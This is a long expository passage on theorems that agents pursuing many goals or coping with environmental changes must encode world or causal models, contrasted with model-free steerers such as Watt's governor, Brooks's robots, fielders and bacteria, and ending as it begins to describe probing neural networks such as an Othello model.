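In the horse-racing example, the bettor's note had to give the exact probability of a win because any price might come up in the afternoon. Two more recent theorems apply the same idea to agents that act. According to a 2025 theorem, an agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment must have a world model. According to a 2024 theorem, an agent that has a single objective but copes with many changes in its environment must have a causal model. In both cases, having a model means that an observer could work it out from the agent's policy.

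### An agent with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start with an environment that has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities stay the same over time and depend only on the current state and action. The agent sees the current state exactly and can eventually get from any state to any other. A full list of the transition probabilities is a world model of this environment.

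The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, perhaps while taking a particular action. Richens and colleagues build longer goals by ordering these sub-goals into sequences and joining sequences with "or". In their example, a maintenance robot has to either fix a faulty machine, which takes a series of actions that each have the right result, or find an engineer and alert her. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

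The agent is a policy, and for simplicity Richens and colleagues assume that it never randomises. It doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to some depth n it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success,

where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy reaches a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it at least 72 per cent of the time. They assume nothing else about the agent, including how it works inside or how it learned.

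### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot can pull on a drawer that sticks, and each pull opens it with probability 0.3. An observer wants to learn this probability just by watching the robot. She picks a number k and gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The robot first turns left or right, which commits it to one option, and then pulls the closed drawer ten times. If it turned left, it meets the goal if the drawer opens at most k times. If it turned right, the drawer must open more than k times.

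The robot can't influence its luck after that. It has unlimited time and can always get back to the closed drawer, so its chance of success is simply the chance that ten pulls produce the right number of openings:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

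An optimal robot turns right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left when k is 3 or more. The observer sees the switch at 3, divides 3 by the ten pulls and estimates the probability as 0.3. In general, the switch comes at the median number of openings, which always differs from the average by at most one. The value of k serves the same purpose as the bookmaker's price, because trying every value reveals how likely the robot takes the event to be.

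A suboptimal robot may switch at slightly the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can choose the less likely option only when that option's chance is at least 90 per cent of the other's. No row of the table has chances that close, so the robot still switches at 3. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could turn left when k is 2, because 0.38 is just over 60 per cent of 0.62. If it did, the observer would estimate the probability as 0.2.

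The observer recovers all the transition probabilities by repeating this for every combination of state, action and result. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the opening move adds another. A goal with N attempts therefore has depth 2N + 1, so the goal with ten pulls has depth 21.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

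|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the greatest goal depth at which the agent is still competent. There is a simple way to read this. If someone watched N attempts and recorded how often the event occurred, the standard deviation of that share would be √(P(1 − P)/N). Since N is (n − 1)/2, the bound is this standard deviation divided by √(1 − δ). An agent that can handle goals of depth n must therefore encode each probability about as precisely as a person could measure it from (n − 1)/2 tries.

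With a failure rate of 0.1 and an event that happens half the time, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.075 at depth 101. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may reach its goals only a tenth as often as the best policy would. For the same event, its bound is still about 0.22 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 10,001. With thousands of tries, one option is almost certain to succeed and the other is almost impossible, unless k is very close to the typical number of successes. An agent that picks the almost impossible option would fall short of even a tenth of the best policy's success rate.

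For rare events, however, the bound can exceed P itself. If P is 0.01 and the failure rate is 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015. This depth corresponds to 50 tries, and the chance that the event never happens in 50 tries is about 0.61. An optimal agent therefore bets on "at most k" for every k, including zero. An agent that took the event to be impossible would make the same choices on all these goals, so an agent can choose optimally here without knowing that the event can happen.

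Richens and colleagues also show that, for small failure rates and long goals, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. Both results assume that the failure rate holds for every goal in question. This is a strong assumption for a real agent, so the researchers ran an experiment on agents that violated it.

The environment was random, with 20 states and 5 actions, and each action had at most five possible results in each state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Every group failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. A simplified version of the method still recovered most of the environment's behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in a probability was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The error was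 roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the average depth the agents could handle, much as expected from the bound.

These agents were an easy test case because each had built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The recovery method used only the agent's choices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour. It does not test whether an agent that learned without building a model would end up encoding one. Beyond a depth of about 100 the errors hardly fell, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

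### Goals one step ahead

The bound is useless for goals of depth one, because n − 1 is then zero. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about agents that care only about the next step. Every goal of such an agent has the form "be in one of these states after the next action". Even if the agent is optimal for all such goals, knowing its policy doesn't narrow down any transition probability.

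For each set of target states, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there. In an environment where every action has the same effects, any choice of actions is optimal, whatever those effects are. An observer with a list of the agent's choices can't rule out such an environment, so the probability she wants to know could be anything from 0 to 1.

The observer can still learn from the choices how actions compare. If an optimal robot pushes a door to open it when it could have pulled, then pushing must work at least as often as pulling. But she can't tell whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or both 0.3. With one-step goals she can only compare unknown probabilities with each other, while the either-or goals let her compare an unknown probability with a number she has picked.

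The result fits the two-round theorem about regulators, in which a memory had to preserve probabilities only if later tasks were varied enough. There is a one-step goal for every set of states, but varying the goal never makes the size of a probability matter. Having many goals therefore requires an agent to have a world model only if the best action also depends on how likely outcomes are.

### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

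The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent can hide its ignorance by randomising. The two chances in an either-or goal add up to one, so a robot that tossed a fair coin to decide its first turn would succeed half the time whatever k was. Its failure rate on these goals would never be above 0.5, and its turns would reveal nothing about the drawer. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Such an agent must favour the likelier option once the two chances are far enough apart. With a failure rate of 0.1, for example, it must do so whenever the likelier option has a chance above about 0.56. The observer looks for the value of k at which the agent's preference changes.

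This makes the estimate less accurate. With N attempts, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For an event that happens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never randomises. At depth 11 it is about 0.59, which is uninformative because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5. L also grows without limit as the failure rate approaches 0.5. Cifuentes considers the loss natural because randomised methods often require less understanding. For example, a well-known randomised test for prime numbers relies on simpler mathematics than its efficient deterministic counterpart.

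Cifuentes shows that the same bound holds when the agent gets only partial information about the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. For example, a robot that can't see anything and moves at random will eventually come across the drawer and pull it, and after enough wandering it will have pulled it ten times. The drawer opens with probability 0.3 on each pull, so the robot's chance of success is the same as if it could see. To do well, it only has to make the right turn at the start.

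The proof depends on two features of the set-up. Goals refer to the real state of the environment, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. Goals also have no deadline, so wandering carries no penalty. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probability. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

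The robot does almost nothing that looks like skilful steering on the original theorem's either-or goals. It bets once on how often the drawer will open, then keeps going back to the drawer. These goals test whether an agent knows probabilities, so it is less surprising that an agent must know them to do well. A system that was excellent at practical jobs but hopeless at such bets would not meet the theorem's conditions.

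Cifuentes makes this a little less artificial by using simpler goals. "At most k openings in 50 pulls" stands for a huge number of sequences joined by "or", one for each order in which the results could come. Each new goal has just two sequences, in which the action either succeeds in all r tries or fails in all s tries. An optimal agent will prefer the successes if P^r is greater than (1 − P)^s.

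The sticky drawer opens with probability 0.3 on each try. The probability of three failures in a row is 0.343, and the probability of four is 0.240. An optimal robot will therefore choose three failures over one opening, and one opening over four failures. An observer who knows only these two choices can work out that the probability of the drawer opening on a given try is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

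She can narrow it down further by varying r and s. For agents that never randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. For a fixed failure rate above zero, this is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. The proof again assumes a failure rate below 0.5, though Cifuentes thinks this restriction is only for convenience here. The agent also needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the statement of the original theorem requires, although the original proof uses only a small selection of those goals.

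### Coping with changes in the environment

The theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the objective fixed and changes the environment. The paper models the environment as a set of variables, some of which cause others. The agent sees some of these variables and makes one decision. The value of the result depends on that decision and on the state of the environment.

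Someone then changes the environment from outside by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a set amount or swapping its values, or by choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows which change was made, or the odds if the choice was random, but it can't experiment in the new conditions before it decides. Richens and Everitt give one example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to make good decisions there without first experimenting on the patients.

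They prove that if the agent decides optimally under all such changes and mixtures of changes, an observer can work out the full causal model from its decisions. This model covers every variable that directly or indirectly affects the decision's value, including those the agent never sees.

The proof looks for the mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give patients a drug for an infection. It is worth one point if the patient has the infection and costs one point otherwise. Patients who drink contaminated water catch the infection with probability 0.8, and the observer wants to find out this number. She tells the doctor that a randomly chosen share q of the patients have been made to drink contaminated water, while the rest have had a vaccine that rules out infection. The doctor can't tell which patients are which. On average, the drug is then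 worth

q(0.8 − 0.2) − (1 − q) = 1.6q − 1

points per patient, which is positive once q is above 0.625. The observer sees the doctor start giving the drug at that share. Since she knows how the points work, she can calculate that the probability must be 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

She can then repeat the exercise with clean water. If the water has no effect on infection, the doctor will start giving the drug at the same share as before. If clean water makes infection unlikely, the doctor won't give the drug even when q is 1. A difference between the results for clean and contaminated water means that the water affects infection. A mere correlation would not produce this difference. For example, if infected people drank more contaminated water only because they were thirstier, making people drink it would not change how many had the infection.

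The online explanation *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition for larger systems. An agent that keeps doing well under many kinds of disturbance must take account of whatever directly affects its objective. The same reasoning applies to the causes of those factors, and so on back through the environment.

### Conditions on the causal theorem

Richens and Everitt exclude tasks in which the same policy is best in every environment. The golfer on the steep green has such a task, because the ball goes in at any angle. They also allow for rare exceptions in which the numbers happen to cancel out. For example, a variable might change how widely a result varies without changing its average, and then it would not affect the decisions of an agent that cares only about the average.

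The result also holds approximately for agents that are nearly optimal. If the agent's expected score is always within a small amount of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to that amount, and the observer may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good approximation to the causal model is enough to find good policies under these changes. So such policies and the causal model contain the same information.

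The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable and with every mixture of those changes, including many it might never meet in practice. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to encode part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish which part. For example, a doctor who has only dealt with changes in her patients' ages may know very little about how their diseases cause each other.

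It is less of a problem that the agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this only makes the task easier, because an agent that can manage without the information could ignore it. An agent that doesn't know about the change therefore needs at least the knowledge required of one that does. Finding out what has changed can also be hard. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, note that two different alterations to a fair coin can both make it land heads three times in four, so an agent can't tell from the new odds alone which alteration occurred.

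The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter to the objective. Its original form therefore applies to a forecaster or a person labelling photographs, but not to most optimizers, which work by changing their surroundings.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents must learn the causal model even when their actions affect the environment. Their examples include a factory robot that uses tools, moves around and transforms products. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) adds the example of a self-driving car, which takes up space in a lane and so changes the traffic and how other people drive. Richens and Everitt had expected such an extension, because their assumption that actions don't affect the environment was mainly meant to simplify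 their proofs.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also present a method for recovering the causal model from an agent's optimal policies, and apply their results to tasks with many successive decisions and only partial information. Under certain conditions, an observer can recover the full causal model from one robust agent, then work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. The extended results still require agents to adapt to changes in the environment, so they don't cover a system that acts well only in familiar conditions.

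### New goals need less causal knowledge than new environments

Richens and colleagues show that an agent that can handle any new goal may still lack causal knowledge that it would need if its environment changed. Their example has two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within a single time step. An optimal agent can plan for any goal if it has the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each new pair of values after each action. But almost any set of transition probabilities fits equally well with X causing Y and with Y causing X.

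For example, suppose a machine has a pump and an indicator light. When an agent presses the start button, both come on nine times out of ten, and otherwise neither does. The pump might power the light, or the light might come on first and set off the pump through a sensor. The agent can't tell which from the transition probabilities, but it doesn't need to, because the same actions are best in both cases, whether its goal is to get the pump running or to have the light come on three times in a row.

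Then somebody removes the bulb. If the pump powers the light, the start button will still start the pump nine times out of ten. If the light starts the pump, the button will no longer work. Suppose there is also a hand pump that works half the time. An agent that needs water and knows the bulb is missing should press the button in the first arrangement and use the hand pump in the second. It can choose well only if it knows whether the pump powers the light or the light starts the pump.

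If the agent had a separate switch for the light, the difference would appear in the transition probabilities for that switch. So a world model contains some causal information. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent with many goals must have.

### What the theorems say about the inside of an agent

The title of the 2025 paper says that general agents *contain* world models, and the paper argues that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Engineers call an agent model-free if it learns what to do without an explicit model of its environment. The theorem shows that if such training succeeds for enough goals, the resulting policy encodes the transition probabilities, not that the training must fail. This may well make learning as hard as modelling the environment, as Richens and colleagues argue, but it does not mean that anything inside the agent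 has to work like a model.

A lookup table that listed an action for every combination of history and goal would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could question it about the drawer just as she questioned the robot. A table covering all possible goals would be impractically large, because in Cifuentes's count the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). Any real agent that could handle them all would need something more compact. A world model with a planner is an obvious candidate, but the theorem does not prove that it is the only one.

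The goals in the proof would fit in a small table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. With 50 tries for each, k ranges from 0 to 49, which gives 100,000 either-or goals. From a given starting state, a machine could do well on all of them with a list of 100,000 opening moves and 400 entries showing how to get from each state to every other.

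In a sense, this list records the drawer's probability, since the 50 entries for the drawer switch from right to left at the point that gives that number. One could therefore object that the list does contain the model. But the machine never uses the entries as a number. If an engineer altered one entry, the machine would respond differently to one goal and the same way to the other 49. In an agent with a single internal variable for the probability, altering that variable could change its choices on many goals at once. If left unaltered, the two agents could behave identically, like the two odd-or-even regulators, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

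Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. They also argue that the model must be encoded in the internal activity of any sufficiently capable agent, because the activity determines the policy. That holds for the activity across all goals taken together, but on any one occasion the activity only has to determine the next action, such as turning left or right. The theorem therefore gives researchers who use probes a reason to look for a world model inside a network, but doesn't guarantee that they will find one in its activity at a particular moment.

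The theorem goes further than results that only let an observer assign beliefs to an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer can fit beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts completely at random. Their theorem assumes that the agent actually succeeds in its environment, so the observer recovers a model of how the environment really behaves. They also give a version for an agent that does well by its own estimate. The same method then recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, but this version assumes that the agent has one.

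### An optimizer with one goal

Neither theorem covers an optimizer that has one fixed goal in one unchanging environment. The theorem about goals requires an observer to compare the agent's choices under different goals, and this agent has only one. If the robot's only task is to open the drawer once, its best policy is to keep pulling, whether each pull works with probability 0.3 or 0.9.

The theorem about changes allows a single objective, but it requires the agent to do well under a very wide range of changes. A room thermostat can cope with new loft insulation, but not with a lit match under its metal strip. To keep the room at 20 degrees despite the match, it would have to somehow account for the strip no longer responding to the air in the room. Most people never expect that of a thermostat, and it can heat a house for decades without meeting the conditions of either theorem.

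## Machines and organisms that steer without a model

Many real optimizers pursue one goal in familiar surroundings, and several have become standard examples of skill without a model. Philosophers and engineers have disputed most of these examples, usually by arguing that some part of the mechanism is a model.

### Watt's governor

A steam engine speeds up when the fire burns hotter and slows down when it has more machinery to drive. In 1788 James Watt adapted a device from windmills to keep the engine's speed nearly constant. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing out and up. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, closing it as they rise and opening it as they fall.

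The arms obey the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where θ is their angle from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The first term swings the balls outward, the second pulls them down and the third slows them. Once the arms have settled, they have no velocity or acceleration, which leaves cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees if the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees if it turns 60 times. No part of the governor solves the equation.

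In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that minds might work like the governor, without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computing governor, which measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change needed, adjusts the valve and starts again. Watt's governor has no such steps, because everything in it happens at once.

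The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which can. For Bechtel, a representation needs a user, something that relies on it in place of the thing it stands for, and here the user is the valve mechanism.

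Van Gelder had anticipated this reply, pointing out that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that the connection between the arms and the speed is too obvious to need the word "representation", but that anyone puzzled by the governor would first have to learn that the arms register the speed. Van Gelder also argued that angle and speed don't correlate properly, since the arms lag whenever the speed changes. Bechtel treats the lag as a partial misrepresentation. Van Gelder's main argument was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for one simply to stand for the other. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing can't stand for something it also affects.

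Bechtel seems right that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The angle is an internal variable, because holding the arms up would cut the steam whatever the engine was doing. But it falls well short of a world model, because nothing in the governor carries information about what the engine will do if the valve opens further. Watt knew what the engine would do, and built a linkage that moves the valve the right way. If a mechanic fitted the valve backwards, the governor would give more and more steam to an engine that was already running too fast.

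Bechtel later went further, claiming in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks* that every control system must use representations. This is close to true by definition, because he describes a controller as having internal operations that carry information about what it controls or what affects it. The claim also requires very little, since Bechtel says in the earlier paper that a system needs stand-ins only for the features that guide its behaviour, not a complete model of its surroundings.

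### Braitenberg's vehicles and Brooks's robots

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary carts in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One of them has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor slows the motor on its own side. Suppose a wheel's speed is 10 minus its sensor's reading. If a lamp stands ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 4 and the right one 3. The left wheel then runs at 6 and the right wheel at 7, so the cart turns left, towards the lamp. Both readings rise as the cart gets closer, so it slows and stops in front of the lamp. If somebody moves the lamp away, the readings fall and the cart sets off again.

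Crossing the two wires makes the cart turn away from the lamp instead. Braitenberg described such carts in terms of love and fear, partly to show how easily onlookers overestimate what is inside a machine. He thought inventing such a cart was much easier than working out its wiring by watching it. The sensor readings are internal variables for the brightness on each side, but nothing in the cart represents the lamp's position or distance. An observer can still assign beliefs to the cart, as Virgo and colleagues showed for any good regulator, but its steering depends partly on its environment.

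The roboticist Rodney Brooks built real machines on similar lines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most robots of the time constructed an internal description of the room, planned a route through it and then followed it. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", Brooks argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. He built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. The lowest layer might keep the robot from hitting things, and the next might make it wander. A robot like this doesn't need a record of where the chairs are, because its sensors detect a chair when it comes near one.

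One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One part of the robot used a laser to find a can and drove until the arm was lined up with the can. The arm's own controller monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning, without receiving any message from the first part. The parts coordinated through the robot's movements, with no shared internal record that there was a can.

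*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) says that a robot can have representations that are "partial models of the world". Critics had taken Brooks to be rejecting all representation, and he calls that criticism invalid. He objected to the detailed, general-purpose descriptions of traditional artificial intelligence and to explicit representations of goals. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later survey named after Brooks's paper of that title, quotes the philosopher Andy Clark on the limits of robots like Brooks's. Clark expected more signs of inner models as tasks became more concerned with things that are distant, abstract or non-existent.

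### How a fielder catches a ball

A fielder in baseball or cricket has a few seconds to reach the spot where a high ball will come down. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that the fielder can get there without estimating the ball's speed and direction or working out where it will land.

If the fielder carried an upright pane of glass one metre in front of his eyes, he would see the ball through a point on the pane that climbs as the ball rises and comes towards him. If the point's climb slows, the ball will drop in front of him, so he should run forwards. If the climb speeds up, the ball will go over his head, so he should run back. If the point climbs at a steady rate, he should keep running as he is.

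Suppose a batter hits a ball that stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres away, straight towards a fielder who starts at 80 metres. Ignore air resistance and measure heights from eye level. If the fielder stands still, he sees the ball through points 23, 40 and 43 centimetres up the pane after one, two and three seconds. The climb has almost stopped, so he needs to come forward. The table shows what he sees if he runs forwards at five metres per second from the start:

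| Time | Ball's distance from batter | Ball's height | Fielder's distance from batter | Height on the pane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 15 m | 75 m | 25 cm |
| 2 s | 30 m | 20 m | 70 m | 50 cm |
| 3 s | 45 m | 15 m | 65 m | 75 cm |

The point now climbs 25 centimetres every second. At four seconds, he and the ball both reach the 60-metre mark.

A real fielder doesn't know in advance that five metres per second is the right speed. He finds it by speeding up or slowing down until the ball rises steadily in his view. He only has to sense whether that rise is slowing or quickening. He never computes the ball's speed, height or distance, the force of gravity or the landing point.

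The rule also works in wind. The point's height on the pane, in metres, equals the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If he keeps the point climbing steadily, this ratio can't fall to zero, so the distance must shrink to zero as the ball drops to eye level. This holds whatever path the ball takes, provided he can run fast enough.

People often describe a simpler rule, which is to keep the angle of view itself constant. By the same reasoning, this brings the fielder to the ball, but it can require him to run impossibly fast. If the fielder in the table fixed his angle after two seconds, he would have to back away five metres by the third second and then cover 15 metres in the last second, faster than any sprinter can run.

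The psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders as they ran for balls fired from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the ball's apparent climb nearly steady. They were still moving when they met the ball, whereas someone who had calculated the landing point might have run there and waited.

This is good evidence that fielders use something like Chapman's rule, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Fielders sometimes turn their backs on a ball hit far over their heads, run, and look up again near where it comes down. The rule can't guide them while they aren't looking, so they must be using at least a rough prediction of the ball's flight.

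### How bacteria climb a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off again in a random direction. It is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, too short to usefully compare the food concentration at its two ends. Instead, its chemistry compares the concentration over the last second or so with that over the few seconds before. If the concentration has been rising, the cell swims for longer before tumbling.

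A cell can reach food by swimming for longer when it is moving up a food gradient than when it is moving down. Suppose it can only swim up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average going up and one second going down. An average pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down, so it drifts upwards at four micrometres per second. The cell never stores the direction of the food. It picks each new direction at random, and picks again sooner when it is heading down the gradient.

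The cell's memory is a set of chemical tags on its receptors. When the concentration of food rises, the receptors become less active and the cell tumbles less. Enzymes then add tags until the receptors return to their usual activity. If an experimenter adds food evenly to the whole dish, the cells swim straighter for a while and then tumble as often as before, even though the concentration stays high. They can therefore respond to a further rise from almost any starting level.

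In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi, Yun Huang, Melvin Simon and John Doyle showed that this adaptation is integral feedback, the method a car's cruise control uses to hold its speed on a long hill. The tags keep a running total of how far the receptors' activity has departed from normal. The team also argued that only a system with integral feedback can return exactly to normal regardless of the precise strengths of its parts. Under the internal model principle, the tags therefore count as a minimal internal model.

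On that reading, a bacterium contains a model of a constant background. The number of tags is a real internal variable, since it varies with the background concentration and affects how the cell swims. But it holds no information about where the food is or how swimming in a given direction would change the concentration. The bacterium is therefore a counterexample to the claim that steering requires a world model, but not to the internal model principle, which makes a narrower claim.

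### Natural selection

Natural selection steers without even a controller. In the nineteenth century, soot blackened the trees around Manchester, so birds could easily find the pale peppered moths resting on them. Collectors there first recorded a dark moth in 1848, and by the end of the century nearly all the local moths were dark. After clean-air laws reduced the soot, pale moths became common again. The population is an optimizer, since it moves towards camouflage from different starting points and regains it when the trees change colour.

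No part of this process represents the target. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would help, and birds eat the moths they can see. The population's genes arguably carry information about the trees, since a biologist could work out from old moths roughly when the bark was dark, but this information is about the past. Nothing in the population predicts what a new mutation will do before some moth has it. The same process gives harmless flies the stripes of wasps, and neither the process nor the fly needs to contain any information about why stripes deter birds.

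### Searching in the world or in a map

In *search in territory vs search in map*, Wentworth separates optimizers by where they try out their options. A program that finds a route on a street map compares routes in a model before anyone drives. A thermostat or a heat-seeking missile acts on the world directly and responds to what happens.

In Wentworth's example, someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. With a balance, she can compare each rock with the reference, throw out any that is heavier, and compare the rest with the best one so far. She finds the right rock without learning what any rock weighs. She could also weigh every rock on a scale, enter the results in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons there, in which case she would be searching a map of the rocks.

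The spreadsheet saves work when she has more than one question. With a thousand rocks, the balance takes between 1,000 and 2,000 weighings, and she has to start again for each new reference weight. With a sorted spreadsheet, she weighs the new reference once and looks up the answer. She can also make the spreadsheet before she knows what the task will be. Wentworth connects this to the two-round theorem about regulators, in which information also arrives before the task.

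A map also introduces new sources of error. The scale may be badly calibrated, or she may lose track of which rock is which. The balance only has to tip the right way, and for the same reason many feedback controllers work well even when their designers slightly misunderstood the system.

Some readers of Wentworth's post doubted that the distinction is sharp. One argued that both searches use the same information and only store it in different places. Another gave the example of a missile that uses satellite navigation to reach the rough location and then homes in with its own sensors. Mixed cases are common, but where the information is stored still matters when the task changes, because somebody has to go back to the pile of unweighed rocks to answer a new question.

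### The cost of trial and error

Searching by acting in the world can take many trials. A padlock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened will need about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most 40. Bacteria and fielders get feedback like these clicks, because every small movement makes their situation detectably better or worse.

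Trial and error also requires that failures be tolerable. A bacterium that swims the wrong way loses only a second, but a pilot can't learn to land by crashing. Fatal errors don't stop natural selection, because they kill individuals while the population survives. If a single error can destroy the whole system, the system has to predict the error or inherit a rule that avoids it.

The environment must also stay the same for long enough. Suppose dark moths leave one per cent more offspring than pale ones, and that offspring always have their parent's colour. The ratio of dark to pale then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For dark moths to go from one in a hundred to 99 in a hundred, the ratio has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes about 920 generations. With an advantage of ten per cent, it takes about 96. If the bark changed colour every 50 generations, selection would mostly be fitting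 the moths to trees that no longer existed. (The Manchester moths changed in about 50 generations, so the dark ones must have had a much larger advantage.)

### When the conditions fail

The governor, the light-seeking cart, the fielder and the bacterium each have a narrow goal, get quick feedback, and rely on a cue closely tied to that goal.

A fielder who follows Chapman's rule can't tell a teammate where the ball will land, because he finds out only by getting there. Brooks's group faced the same limit when they wanted a robot to go to any place a person chose. Maja Matarić's robot Toto followed walls much as its predecessors did, but it also built a map, much sparser than a floor plan, by storing each landmark it passed and linking it to its neighbours. To reach a chosen landmark, Toto sent a signal through these links from the goal back to its current position and followed the shortest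 route.

Slow feedback causes a different problem. Suppose a woman in a shower adjusts the tap every ten seconds, each time by the amount that would correct the temperature she feels. If the water reaches her at once, one adjustment is enough. If it takes ten seconds to come through the pipe, she is always correcting the error from ten seconds earlier. If the water starts five degrees too cold, the error at the tap will be −5, −5, 0, 5, 5, 0, −5 and so on, without ever settling.

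She could fix this without a model by turning the tap only a quarter as far each time, but she would wait longer for comfortable water. To get there quickly, she has to keep track of changes that haven't come through the pipe yet and allow for them when she next turns the tap. Delay therefore makes a model necessary only when a slow response isn't good enough.

The optimizer keeps following the cue even when the cue doesn't lead to the target. In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* gathers around certain chemicals it can't use as food, because they fit the same receptors as chemicals it can use. He also found that it was not attracted to some chemicals it could use as food.

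## Experiments that look for world models inside trained networks

Trained neural networks are much harder to inspect than Watt's governor, where anyone can work out what the parts do by watching them. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well, and nobody decides what any of them should stand for. Researchers therefore use probes and alter the network's internal activity to find out whether it contains a model of some part of the world.

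### Reading activity and altering it

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, which is that layer's activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activity contains information about one square on a game board. She records the activity for thousands of positions, along with the true contents of the square, and trains a probe to predict the contents from the activity. The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each possible answer k it computes a score

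s_k = w_k · x,

which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activity x, and it picks the answer with the highest score.

Even if the probe succeeds on new positions, the network may not use the information. Li and colleagues describe a network with a world model in one half of its activity and an output that depends only on the other half. A probe could easily find an unused model by accident, because activity often consists of hundreds of numbers, and some weighted sum of them may well match a simple fact about the world.

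To test whether the network uses the information, the researcher changes the activity until the probe gives a different answer, then lets the network finish its computation. With a linear probe, she can do this by adding to the activity the weights w_k for the answer she wants. If the network uses the information, its output should change as if the square itself had changed. Bending a thermostat's strip with a finger is the same kind of test. She also needs a comparison, such as changes of the same size in random directions, because a large enough disturbance will alter almost any network's output.

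### A board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

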